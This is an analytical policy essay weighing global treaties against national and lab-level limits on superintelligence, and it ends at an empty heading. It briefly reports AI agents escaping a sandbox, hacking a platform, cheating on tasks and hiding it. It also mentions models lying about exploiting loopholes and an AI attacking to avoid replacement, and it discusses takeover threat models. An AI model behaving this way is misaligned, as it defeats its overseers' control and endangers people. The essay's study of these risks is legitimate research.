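# Must control of superintelligence be global? The case for worldwide limits and the case for acting through chips, labs and national law

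## What global and local control of superintelligence mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would be much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many AI companies say they aim to, and some researchers and company leaders think it could lead to human extinction. Proposals to limit its development differ in what they would limit and whom they would bind. Global control means limits that bind every state and company able to build superintelligence, whatever institution administers them. Local control means limits that one country, a group of allies or a single company imposes without its rivals' agreement.

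### How companies build and use AI

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. An automated process called training, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this matters for safety because nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or edit the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. They all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit.

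Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. Researchers measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own a cluster that size. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive physical objects, but a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Anyone who wants limits can therefore try to govern the chips (compute governance) or the companies that use them (lab governance).

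A lab can deploy a finished model, or put it to use, either inside the company or by releasing it to the public. Internal use includes AI research. A lab can release a model through a paid service or by publishing its weights, and anyone may download and run an open-weight model. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. This process can advance far through internal use, before any customer or regulator has seen a product.

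As of December 2026 no system is superintelligent, but AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In June he had argued that the company's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, proved that AI was strategically important for whole nations. Progress sped up sharply from about the summer, mainly because AI had become good at building its successors, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Control has not kept up. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment this summer to cheat on their tasks, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concealed what they were doing. Martin counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all American, as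 the top four companies. Chinese labs such as Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, are some months behind.

### The main camps

MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI want a worldwide prohibition, and ControlAI holds that the only way to avert the danger is to ensure that superintelligence is "not built by any actor". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the US and Chinese governments to slow down together, and in its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, they put off superintelligence until 2040. Anthropic wants the leading labs to slow down without stopping, and the democracies to stay ahead meanwhile. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. Another camp rejects limits. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose it, this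 camp wants no mandatory tests, no export controls on chips and continued open release of American model weights, because it believes that rules would let China win and that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

### Four claims that often run together

Arguments for global control tend to move quickly from the size of the danger to the shape of an institution. "Risks that are global in consequence require governance that is global in reach," writes Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, who goes on to recommend that a body working with the United Nations should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That short passage contains several claims, and a fourth often travels with them:

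- If superintelligence goes wrong, the harm will be worldwide.
- Every state able to build it must take part in the limits.
- A world institution must run those limits.
- Nothing useful can be done before all agree.

Worldwide harm is the least disputed of these among people who worry about superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose a treaty to halt development, but they write that a state that loses control of its AI endangers the security of all states. An escaped system could copy itself into data centres in many countries or spread a pathogen across borders.

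The conclusion that every capable state must take part depends on a further premise, that a state left out would still reach superintelligence, and soon enough to matter. Scher and colleagues accept this premise, arguing that if only the cautious stop, the rest will carry on. The newsletter essay *America First* questions it, because Chinese labs may owe much of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, slower American progress would mean slower Chinese progress, with "No treaty required". The essay admits that this is speculation, and its evidence is thin, consisting of a handful of social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. But somebody could test the claim by measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from public American ones.

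"Take part" is also ambiguous, because a state can agree to limits or have them forced on it. Scher and colleagues say that a halt "must extend to all countries", but they also expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could suppress AI development in countries that stay out. The limits they propose must therefore apply everywhere, even if some states never agree to them. The AI Futures Project doesn't require every government to agree either. It recommends a deal "between all major world powers", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

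MIRI's draft agreement is the clearest example of global limits without a world government or anything like one. It would put an Executive Council in charge, at first just the United States and China, which would decide unanimously and could veto the decisions of a technical body below it. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer parties can change the rules faster, and because these two countries already hold most of the power over AI. Ryan makes two opposing arguments that do not depend on how far the harm would spread: inspectors need to see into places where no political trust exists, and states will not cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. The inspection argument is weaker than it looks, since two rivals can inspect each other without a world body, as Washington and Moscow did under the START I arms treaty. The argument about legitimacy is better, because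 many developing countries have weak health systems and cyber defences, and a council of two would leave them exposed to decisions taken elsewhere. But it has to be defended separately, since the fact that harm would be worldwide does not establish it.

Few people argue outright that nothing useful can be done until everyone agrees. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) comes close, using game theory to explain why a slowdown by one side "doesn't work". The organisations that most want a global agreement act as if national steps are worth taking. MIRI sketches a path that begins with the United States and China each tracking AI chips and research at home. ControlAI drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced in the British parliament, to ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and oblige the government to seek a global ban.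 Private members' bills of this kind rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes. In the United States, the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes the same pairing of a domestic ban with a policy of pursuing international agreements. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says it would prefer a worldwide deal but would support American limits without one, partly because Chinese labs would then have weaker models to distill and less to steal, and partly because rules tried out at home could later go into a treaty.

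Much of this disagreement comes from treating measures that are not enough on their own as useless. ControlAI (2026) calls for a coalition of countries with national bans as well as international agreements, which is consistent with its view that only a worldwide prohibition removes the danger. A national ban can still help persuade other governments to join, or lower the odds of an accident in the country that passes it. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about the political prospects of both domestic and international regulation, but more hopeful about domestic regulation.

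Someone can therefore accept that the harm would be worldwide and deny the rest without contradiction. They might think that a runaway system would endanger everyone on Earth, but that the United States and its allies can keep every other country from building one by withholding chips, whether or not those countries consent. On that view, the world needs no new institution, and the US government has plenty to do this year. The facts may not support this view.

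### What the limits are for

People who say "control" may want quite different things, and the answer to "global or local?" can change with the aim.

Some people want to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would postpone it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A halt that long has to be global, because a developer who is behind and outside the limits would have ample time to catch up. A short halt does not have to be global, and the simplest option on the AI Futures Project's list for the United States is a temporary pause that would apply only to American companies.

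Others want a slower pace, or "pacing", which the AI Futures Project defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction of one or more countries. Pacing appeals to the labs partly because of fatalism. Martin finds a shared belief in the industry that if a technology can be invented, someone will invent it, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical but a slowdown feasible. There is still no settled standard for a proper pace. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) ask whether a standard should refer to capability thresholds, the allocation of compute, or how a company divides its resources between serving present models and developing new ones. One country can slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts, measured by the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A longer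 slowdown requires the followers to agree to it or someone to hold them back.

Safe release is the most local of the safety aims. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that outside testers examine powerful models, and that government be able to block or reverse the deployment of any that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Ryan reports that Amodei's preferred comparison is with aviation, where an aircraft that fails its tests stays on the ground. A government can impose such a rule on products sold in its own market without foreign permission. The rule offers much less protection against a model that causes damage while still in internal use, or against weights that a foreign lab has already published.

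The last aim is to keep rivals behind. It is inherently local, because no rival will sign an agreement meant to keep it behind. It also interferes with the other aims. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind, which gives a cautious person a reason to favour export controls on chips, but those controls also give the targeted country reason to suspect that safety is a pretext for containing it. The aims conflict directly over a treaty. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement and think the agreement is worth it, while someone whose first aim is to keep that lead would see its loss as a reason to refuse.

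### A mixed position: Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 combines most of these aims and moves from local to global measures. Amodei says outright that pacing "does not mean halting" model training; it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. The steps are these:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the lab trains its models as well as the models themselves. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
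2. *Democratic coordination.* Leading labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

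The step that Anthropic took alone makes promises checkable but does not by itself slow the company down. The slowing comes mostly with the second step, which needs competitors to move too because, as Martin describes it, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each is unwilling to hold back without some assurance that the others will not exploit its restraint. (Anthropic has since adopted further voluntary measures.) Leicht and Singer observed in September that President Trump had shown no interest in government backing for the idea, and that antitrust law might even let him stop the companies from coordinating.

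For the international step, Amodei wants both cooperation with China and an advantage over it. The September essay also urged Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to curb smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. By November Amodei had made these controls part of the third step, in which the United States would pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

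Chinese critics attacked the combination. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator whom Stan cites, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Ryan had made a related complaint in June about an earlier Amodei proposal, which put a coalition of democracies first and left universal participation as a hope for later. Amodei can answer that the three steps need not happen in order, so talks with Beijing can begin before the democracies finish theirs. Singer doubts that China's refusal is permanent and thinks it may soften if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

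## Why one unrestrained developer may be enough to cause disaster

People who want limits to bind every capable state and company usually reason from the least careful of them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control.
2. The harm would reach everyone on Earth.
3. Nobody else could stop it once somebody had built it.
4. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the least careful developer able to build one.

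Scher and colleagues argue that control would probably fail, citing easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still prompt models to give answers that their makers had tried to block, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied about it. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that some methods that work on weaker systems will fail on vastly smarter ones, after which there may be nobody left to try again. All this gives good reason to distrust present methods, but it doesn't show how likely control is to fail, and the rest of the argument is quite sensitive to that probability.

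Yudkowsky would regulate products according to whom they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can decide where to live. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks it calls for treaties. If Iceland were the only country that allowed the data centres needed to build it, everyone else would be in as much danger as the Icelanders.

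ControlAI's head, Miotti (2026), writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that even if one brilliant scientist worked out how to control superintelligence, nothing would stop a different company or country from rushing ahead. This argument is not quite complete, because the scientist could publish the solution for careless developers to copy. But they would also have to use it, and a developer in a hurry may skip a safety method that is slow or expensive.

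### From Bostrom's singleton to a worldwide ban

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the structure of this argument before large language models existed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as a dangerous arms race. Bostrom thought support for a singleton might grow gradually as people saw the need for one, or that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI might create one by keeping everyone else from catching up. The first route resembles what advocates of a treaty propose, and the second resembles what advocates of a careful leader propose.

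Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed technologies, but a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the example of a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Only nine states have real nuclear bombs, which need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to produce. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible acts, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as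 the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Some black balls would empower lone killers, while others would tempt powerful states. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of the second kind. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. In such a case, Bostrom writes, more caution by one actor "may not help much". Where the danger is an accident, caution by the first actor to develop the technology helps only if many careless actors do not follow. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, and he did not argue that superintelligence in particular would escape control.

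In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too short and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the country was not seeking an advantage over it.

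In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states the argument. They hold that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, describes a long global ban as the only real way forward. The structure of the argument hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider the danger nearly certain, while Bostrom treated it as an open question.

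### Weakest links, best shots and sums

If everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, it is what economists call a weakest-link public good. Safety from a runaway superintelligence would be a public good, like clean air, because people could enjoy it without using it up and nobody could keep it from others. Textbooks used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. The amount everyone gets can equal the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good), as when each person guards one link of a chain, or the largest (a best-shot good).

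The economist Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied these distinctions to states. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country with the right missile can save the rest. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the disease has to disappear from every country. Slowing climate change is additive. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) notes that it can easily happen without Monaco or Montenegro.

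Yudkowsky draws the same contrast without the terminology. He argues that stopping one coal-fired power station from being built leaves the world slightly less warm, but shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't prevent 5% of the deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

The comparison with polio holds only in part. A failed state can ruin an eradication campaign because it cannot vaccinate its people, but it could not build superintelligence. The danger comes from the few rich and competent actors who could build it and may not want to stop. This problem fits Barrett's separate chapter on "mutual restraint", where states agree on what *not* to do.

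Hirshleifer also showed that people hold back less when contributing to weakest-link goods than to additive ones, and more when contributing to best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Nobody can leave a weakest-link good to others, because a shortfall by any one person lowers the total for everyone, including that person. This is encouraging for a treaty, because every capable government would have a selfish reason to comply if it believed that one breach would kill its own citizens.

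But the same rule can also make every developer give up on restraint. A developer that is sure somebody else will go ahead will see no point in holding back. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has given roughly this reason for taking part in the race, saying that superintelligence would come even without him.

### How much one developer's restraint helps

Suppose *n* developers each build a superintelligence, and each has the same probability *p* of causing an irreversible disaster, independently of the others. The probability that none of them causes a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

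| Risk per developer | Two developers | One of the two stops | Six developers | One of the six stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 47% | 41% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With two developers, restraint by one removes nearly half of the danger if *p* is 0.1, but less than a twentieth if *p* is 0.95. So with two developers, partial restraint is nearly useless only if *p* is high. With more developers, a moderate *p* is enough to make it nearly useless, as the row for 50% shows.

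The phrase "nearly useless" also needs some care. Cutting the risk from 99.75% to 95% is a gain of 4.75 percentage points, about half the gain in the low-risk case. By any ordinary standard, a policy that raised humanity's chance of survival that much would be a great success, and it looks futile because a 95% risk remains.

When *p*, the chance that any one developer causes disaster, is very small, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. Six developers with a 1% risk each create a total risk of just under 6%, and each one who stops removes about one point, much as closing a power station cuts some carbon emissions. As *p* approaches 1, safety becomes a weakest-link good, because a single developer is enough to make disaster likely. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) covers some of the cases in between, treating Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of "weaker-link"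 and "better-shot" goods. Whether superintelligence is a weakest-link problem therefore depends partly on how hard it is to control.

Most published estimates are far below 95%. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's Amodei has said 10% to 25%. These are guesses about AI as a whole, so the risk from any single developer would be no higher and probably lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is unacceptable and justifies a worldwide halt. They may well be right, but a 10% risk is no reason to think that a halt by only some developers would achieve little. They need another argument for that, such as their claim that the developers left out would soon catch up.

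A high *p* makes partial restraint look pointless, but it would also make a universal ban easier to agree on if governments believed it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if its leaders expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They expect no such recklessness from leaders who see superintelligence as suicide. If governments think the danger is modest, a ban will be harder to get, and what a few countries do by themselves will matter more.

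### When one developer's risk depends on another's

The formula assumes that each developer's risk of causing disaster is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Developers train similar networks by similar methods, so if those methods produce systems that nobody can control for one developer, they will probably do so for the others.

If the risks are perfectly linked, either every developer's system escapes or none does. With a *p* of 0.1, the total risk is 10% whether one developer goes ahead or six do, so stopping all but one would not reduce it. If half of each developer's 10% instead comes from a flaw they all share and half from their own mistakes, two developers create a total risk of about 15%, which falls to 10% if one stops. That reduction is still worthwhile, but it is only about half as large as it would be if the risks were independent.

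This helps the case for global limits, which no longer requires a high *p*. Someone might give Yudkowsky and Soares a 50% chance of being right about present methods. If they are right, the danger comes from every lab, and slowing one lab hardly reduces it. More time would help if researchers used it to find better methods that the remaining developers then adopted.

Restraint by one developer can also change how the others behave. Yudkowsky expects them to take over its work. If Google shut down its AI research, he writes, the researchers would move to other companies, and if a government ruined one lab, its rivals would buy the chips. But restraint could instead slow the others if they depend on copying the leader, as some suspect of Chinese labs, or make them more careful if they cut corners mainly because they fear being overtaken.

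The total risk depends heavily on which developer stops. Imagine a careful leader with a 5% risk of causing disaster and a careless follower with a 40% risk. If both go ahead, the total risk is 43%. If only the follower stops, it is 5%, and if only the leader stops, it is 40%. If the leader's withdrawal calms the race enough to halve the follower's risk, the total falls to 20%. But if the follower hires the leader's staff, rushes and reaches a risk of 50%, the leader's restraint has made the world less safe than if both had carried on. These numbers are invented. No one has measured the real ones, so anyone who says confidently that a pause by one country would help or hurt is making an assumption about them.

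### Could a careful leader protect everyone?

The weakest part of the argument so far is the assumption that a safe superintelligence would do nothing about an unsafe one. If the careful leader builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and uses it to protect the world, the careless follower no longer matters much. The total risk in the example would then be the leader's own 5%. Safety would be a best-shot good, and a leader who stopped out of caution would raise the risk to 40%.

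Bostrom had already raised this possibility in his early paper, and in 2019 he noted that one sufficiently dominant superpower could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. The possibility also gives a cautious lab a respectable reason to want to stay ahead.

Scher and colleagues make their main argument in reply to a different suggestion, that society could build defences and adapt, as it does with most dangerous technologies. They say some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker because attacking takes few resources and defending is almost impossible. Even a defence that works may come too late. Engineers might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI able to attack them would probably arrive first. Superintelligence could also invent new kinds of weapon, and defenders would have to cope with all of them. Scher and colleagues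 think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Nobody can check this claim, because the weapons don't exist yet, but a single such weapon would make it true.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, by the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, reaches a less certain conclusion about whether AI that does what its operators want could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over. The defender has to obey the law, while the attacker can break into servers and use stolen money to hire people. But the defender would also have advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff and help from the authorities, and a government could give it more freedom than a company has. The Observatory suggests several imperfect layers of defence, each of which may catch what another misses. But if the attacker can take over by winning in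 a single field, such as biological weapons, a developer protecting everybody would have to succeed in every such field.

The Observatory also gives a reason to doubt that the first dangerous system would be unstoppable. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might attack as soon as it had any chance of winning. That attack could fail, which would warn everyone else.

Technologies that favour attack are a serious problem for a leader who waits to be attacked and tries to survive it, but much less of one for a leader who prevents anybody else from building a dangerous system. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes ends up close to the second approach in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He expects well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs that can do roughly whatever people can, to fail as defenders in many scenarios,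 partly because people would not trust them with enough power. The measures he thinks might work are extreme: forcibly stopping the creation of all AGIs, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction.

If the leading developer stops others from building, Scher and colleagues must rely on their first premise, that the leader could not control its own system either. A careful lab might answer that it would use early AI systems to do the safety research for later ones, an approach Anthropic's researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if the lab acted with far more caution than the field shows today, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble, because AI capable enough to solve the control problem may already be dangerous. The two sides differ mainly over how likely a careful lab is to keep control. Someone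 who puts the chance at 95% has reason to want that lab in front, but at 5% they would have every reason to want it stopped along with the others.

A leader who succeeded would also have extraordinary power. Scher and colleagues estimate that between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence that did as it was told, with little public oversight. Bostrom's objection to a singleton applies here too. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does, with no other states to overtake it or take in its refugees. A leader who kept every rival from building superintelligence would also have imposed global limits, but without others' consent. To do that, it would have to finish its own system safely and begin stopping the others before the careless follower finished, so a lead of a few months might be too short.

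## How much time a country gains by slowing down alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt on other countries, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures measure the time until someone else matches the best models of the day. That developer would still have to reach superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

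### How far behind China is

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains two ways to state the gap. Most published figures give the time since the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Someone deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's present best, which can only be forecast.

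The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' scores on many tests into a single index. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the level of capability that best explains each model's scores. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gives a rough idea of the national gap.

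Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate over whether China had caught up. scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on a preliminary calculation of its score on the Epoch index. The forward-looking estimates were longer. Moonshot would need about 8.6 months from the April launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match that model, and the overall Chinese trend implied 11 months. K3 was less than two months behind on another popular index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

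Some test results cannot be converted into months. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), published in July by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, included a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Yet in April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% in Stanford University's yearly AI Index. A country can nearly match its rivals on common tests and still be far behind in a skill that matters for security.

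The latest figures are a little higher than those from the summer. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Ahmed (2026) reported the same month, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

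Nearly all of these figures compare models that companies have announced, and labs often have better ones in-house. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. According to scaling01, American labs also test more thoroughly for safety before release, which could add another month to the gap. Six months is a reasonable working figure, but the lead could easily be four months or ten.

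### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead at the normal pace of progress. The leader slows to a speed *f* and the follower moves at a speed *s*, where 1 is the normal pace. After *t* months the follower has made *st* months' worth of normal progress. To draw level, it must make up the original *L* and also the *ft* that the leader has added in the meantime. So *st* = *L* + *ft*, which gives:

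*t* = *L* / (*s* − *f*)

If *s* is no greater than *f*, the follower never catches up. The table gives examples for a six-month lead. Its last column, *t* − *ft*, shows how far the leader has fallen behind its normal schedule when the follower catches up.

| Follower's speed (*s*) | Leader's speed (*f*) | Months until parity | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
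| 0.7 | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |

A country with a six-month lead over a follower moving at full speed can delay the frontier by six months, whether it stops or only slows down. If it stops, the follower catches up in six months. If it halves its speed, it stays ahead for twelve months but makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so the frontier is still six months behind schedule. The delay is longer only if the follower is slower, and in that case a gentle slowdown gains more time than a halt.

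The speed of the follower therefore matters as much as the size of the lead, and it may depend on what the leader does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish Chinese capabilities built on domestic chips, talent and data from those derived from the United States. The second group comes from sources such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models to speed up research. Chinese labs also use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American labs stopped improving their models and publishing their methods, Chinese labs would lose much of this help.

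In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the United States' raw lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimated, from judgement rather than measurement, that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies China would move at between one third and two thirds of its normal speed.

A lab that depended entirely on distillation would also slow down as it approached the leader's level, and it could not overtake. Chinese labs are not that dependent. *America First* argues that Chinese progress follows American progress, but it acknowledges that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use. Chinese labs have fewer chips, yet their scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American scores since about autumn 2025. Distillation may be part of the reason, as scaling01 suggests, but catching up is also easier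 than leading, and labs can tune their models to well-known tests.

A halt could make China speed up, if its government saw a chance to take the lead and put more money into AI. Theft is a bigger threat, because a spy who copies an American lab's model weights removes its lead at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American labs are far from secure against foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China might get the same models almost immediately. If the labs slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might have a larger lead once AI surpassed humans.

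### When AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement can make a short lead more valuable. If AI triples the speed of the leader's research before the follower gets the same benefit, a six-month lead amounts to eighteen months of progress at the old pace. The economic or military advantage may grow even faster. In a hypothetical example from a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring its owner an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring an extra 20%. Time spent at this stage is also more useful for safety, because the leader has more capable AI to help with the research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants most of a slowdown to come late.

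But the same process can quickly use up a lead. If the follower's AI has also tripled the speed of its research, *s* is 3, and a leader that halts when it is six months ahead at the normal pace of research has only two months before the follower catches up. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027 and thinks superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. If that is right, six months is a large share of the time remaining, but waiting to use the lead is risky.

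### Spending a lead on safety

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI see its lead as time to spend on safety. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out four plans, each for a different level of political will to stop AI from escaping control.

| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety |
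|---|---|---|
| A | Enough for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | A long slowdown, perhaps ten years |
| B | The US government makes the lead of American companies a top security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company cares but gets little government help | Much of a lead of two to nine months |
| D | The leading company does not take the danger very seriously | A few dozen staff at most, with about 3% of the company's compute |

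A country that slows down alone is following something like Greenblatt's Plan B, which assumes a lead of one to three years. Measured leads are mostly shorter, at four to twelve months, so the government would have to use its lead to slow down and also lengthen it by improving security or holding rivals back.

How much a national slowdown would reduce the risk is mostly guesswork. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI, progressing at full speed, takes a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% in that case, and at around 40% if regulators slow American labs as much as they can while keeping them ahead of China. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone can think a national slowdown is well worth having and still far from enough.

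Amodei's case for a lead begins with what happens when neither side has one. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that without very strong evidence of danger, it would be rational for both the United States and China to keep going, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Opponents of American safety laws say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". On this view, only a country with a lead can slow down without losing. Anthropic argues that democracies already have such a lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

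The formula supports part of Amodei's argument. When *L* is zero, a country falls behind as soon as it slows down unless its rival slows down too. But two equal rivals could slow down together if each could check on the other, and a country that has only just fallen behind may be more willing to make such a deal than one that is losing badly. Amodei's argument is a good reason to want a lead if no agreement is possible, but a weaker reason to give up on reaching an agreement.

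### What ordinary safety rules would cost

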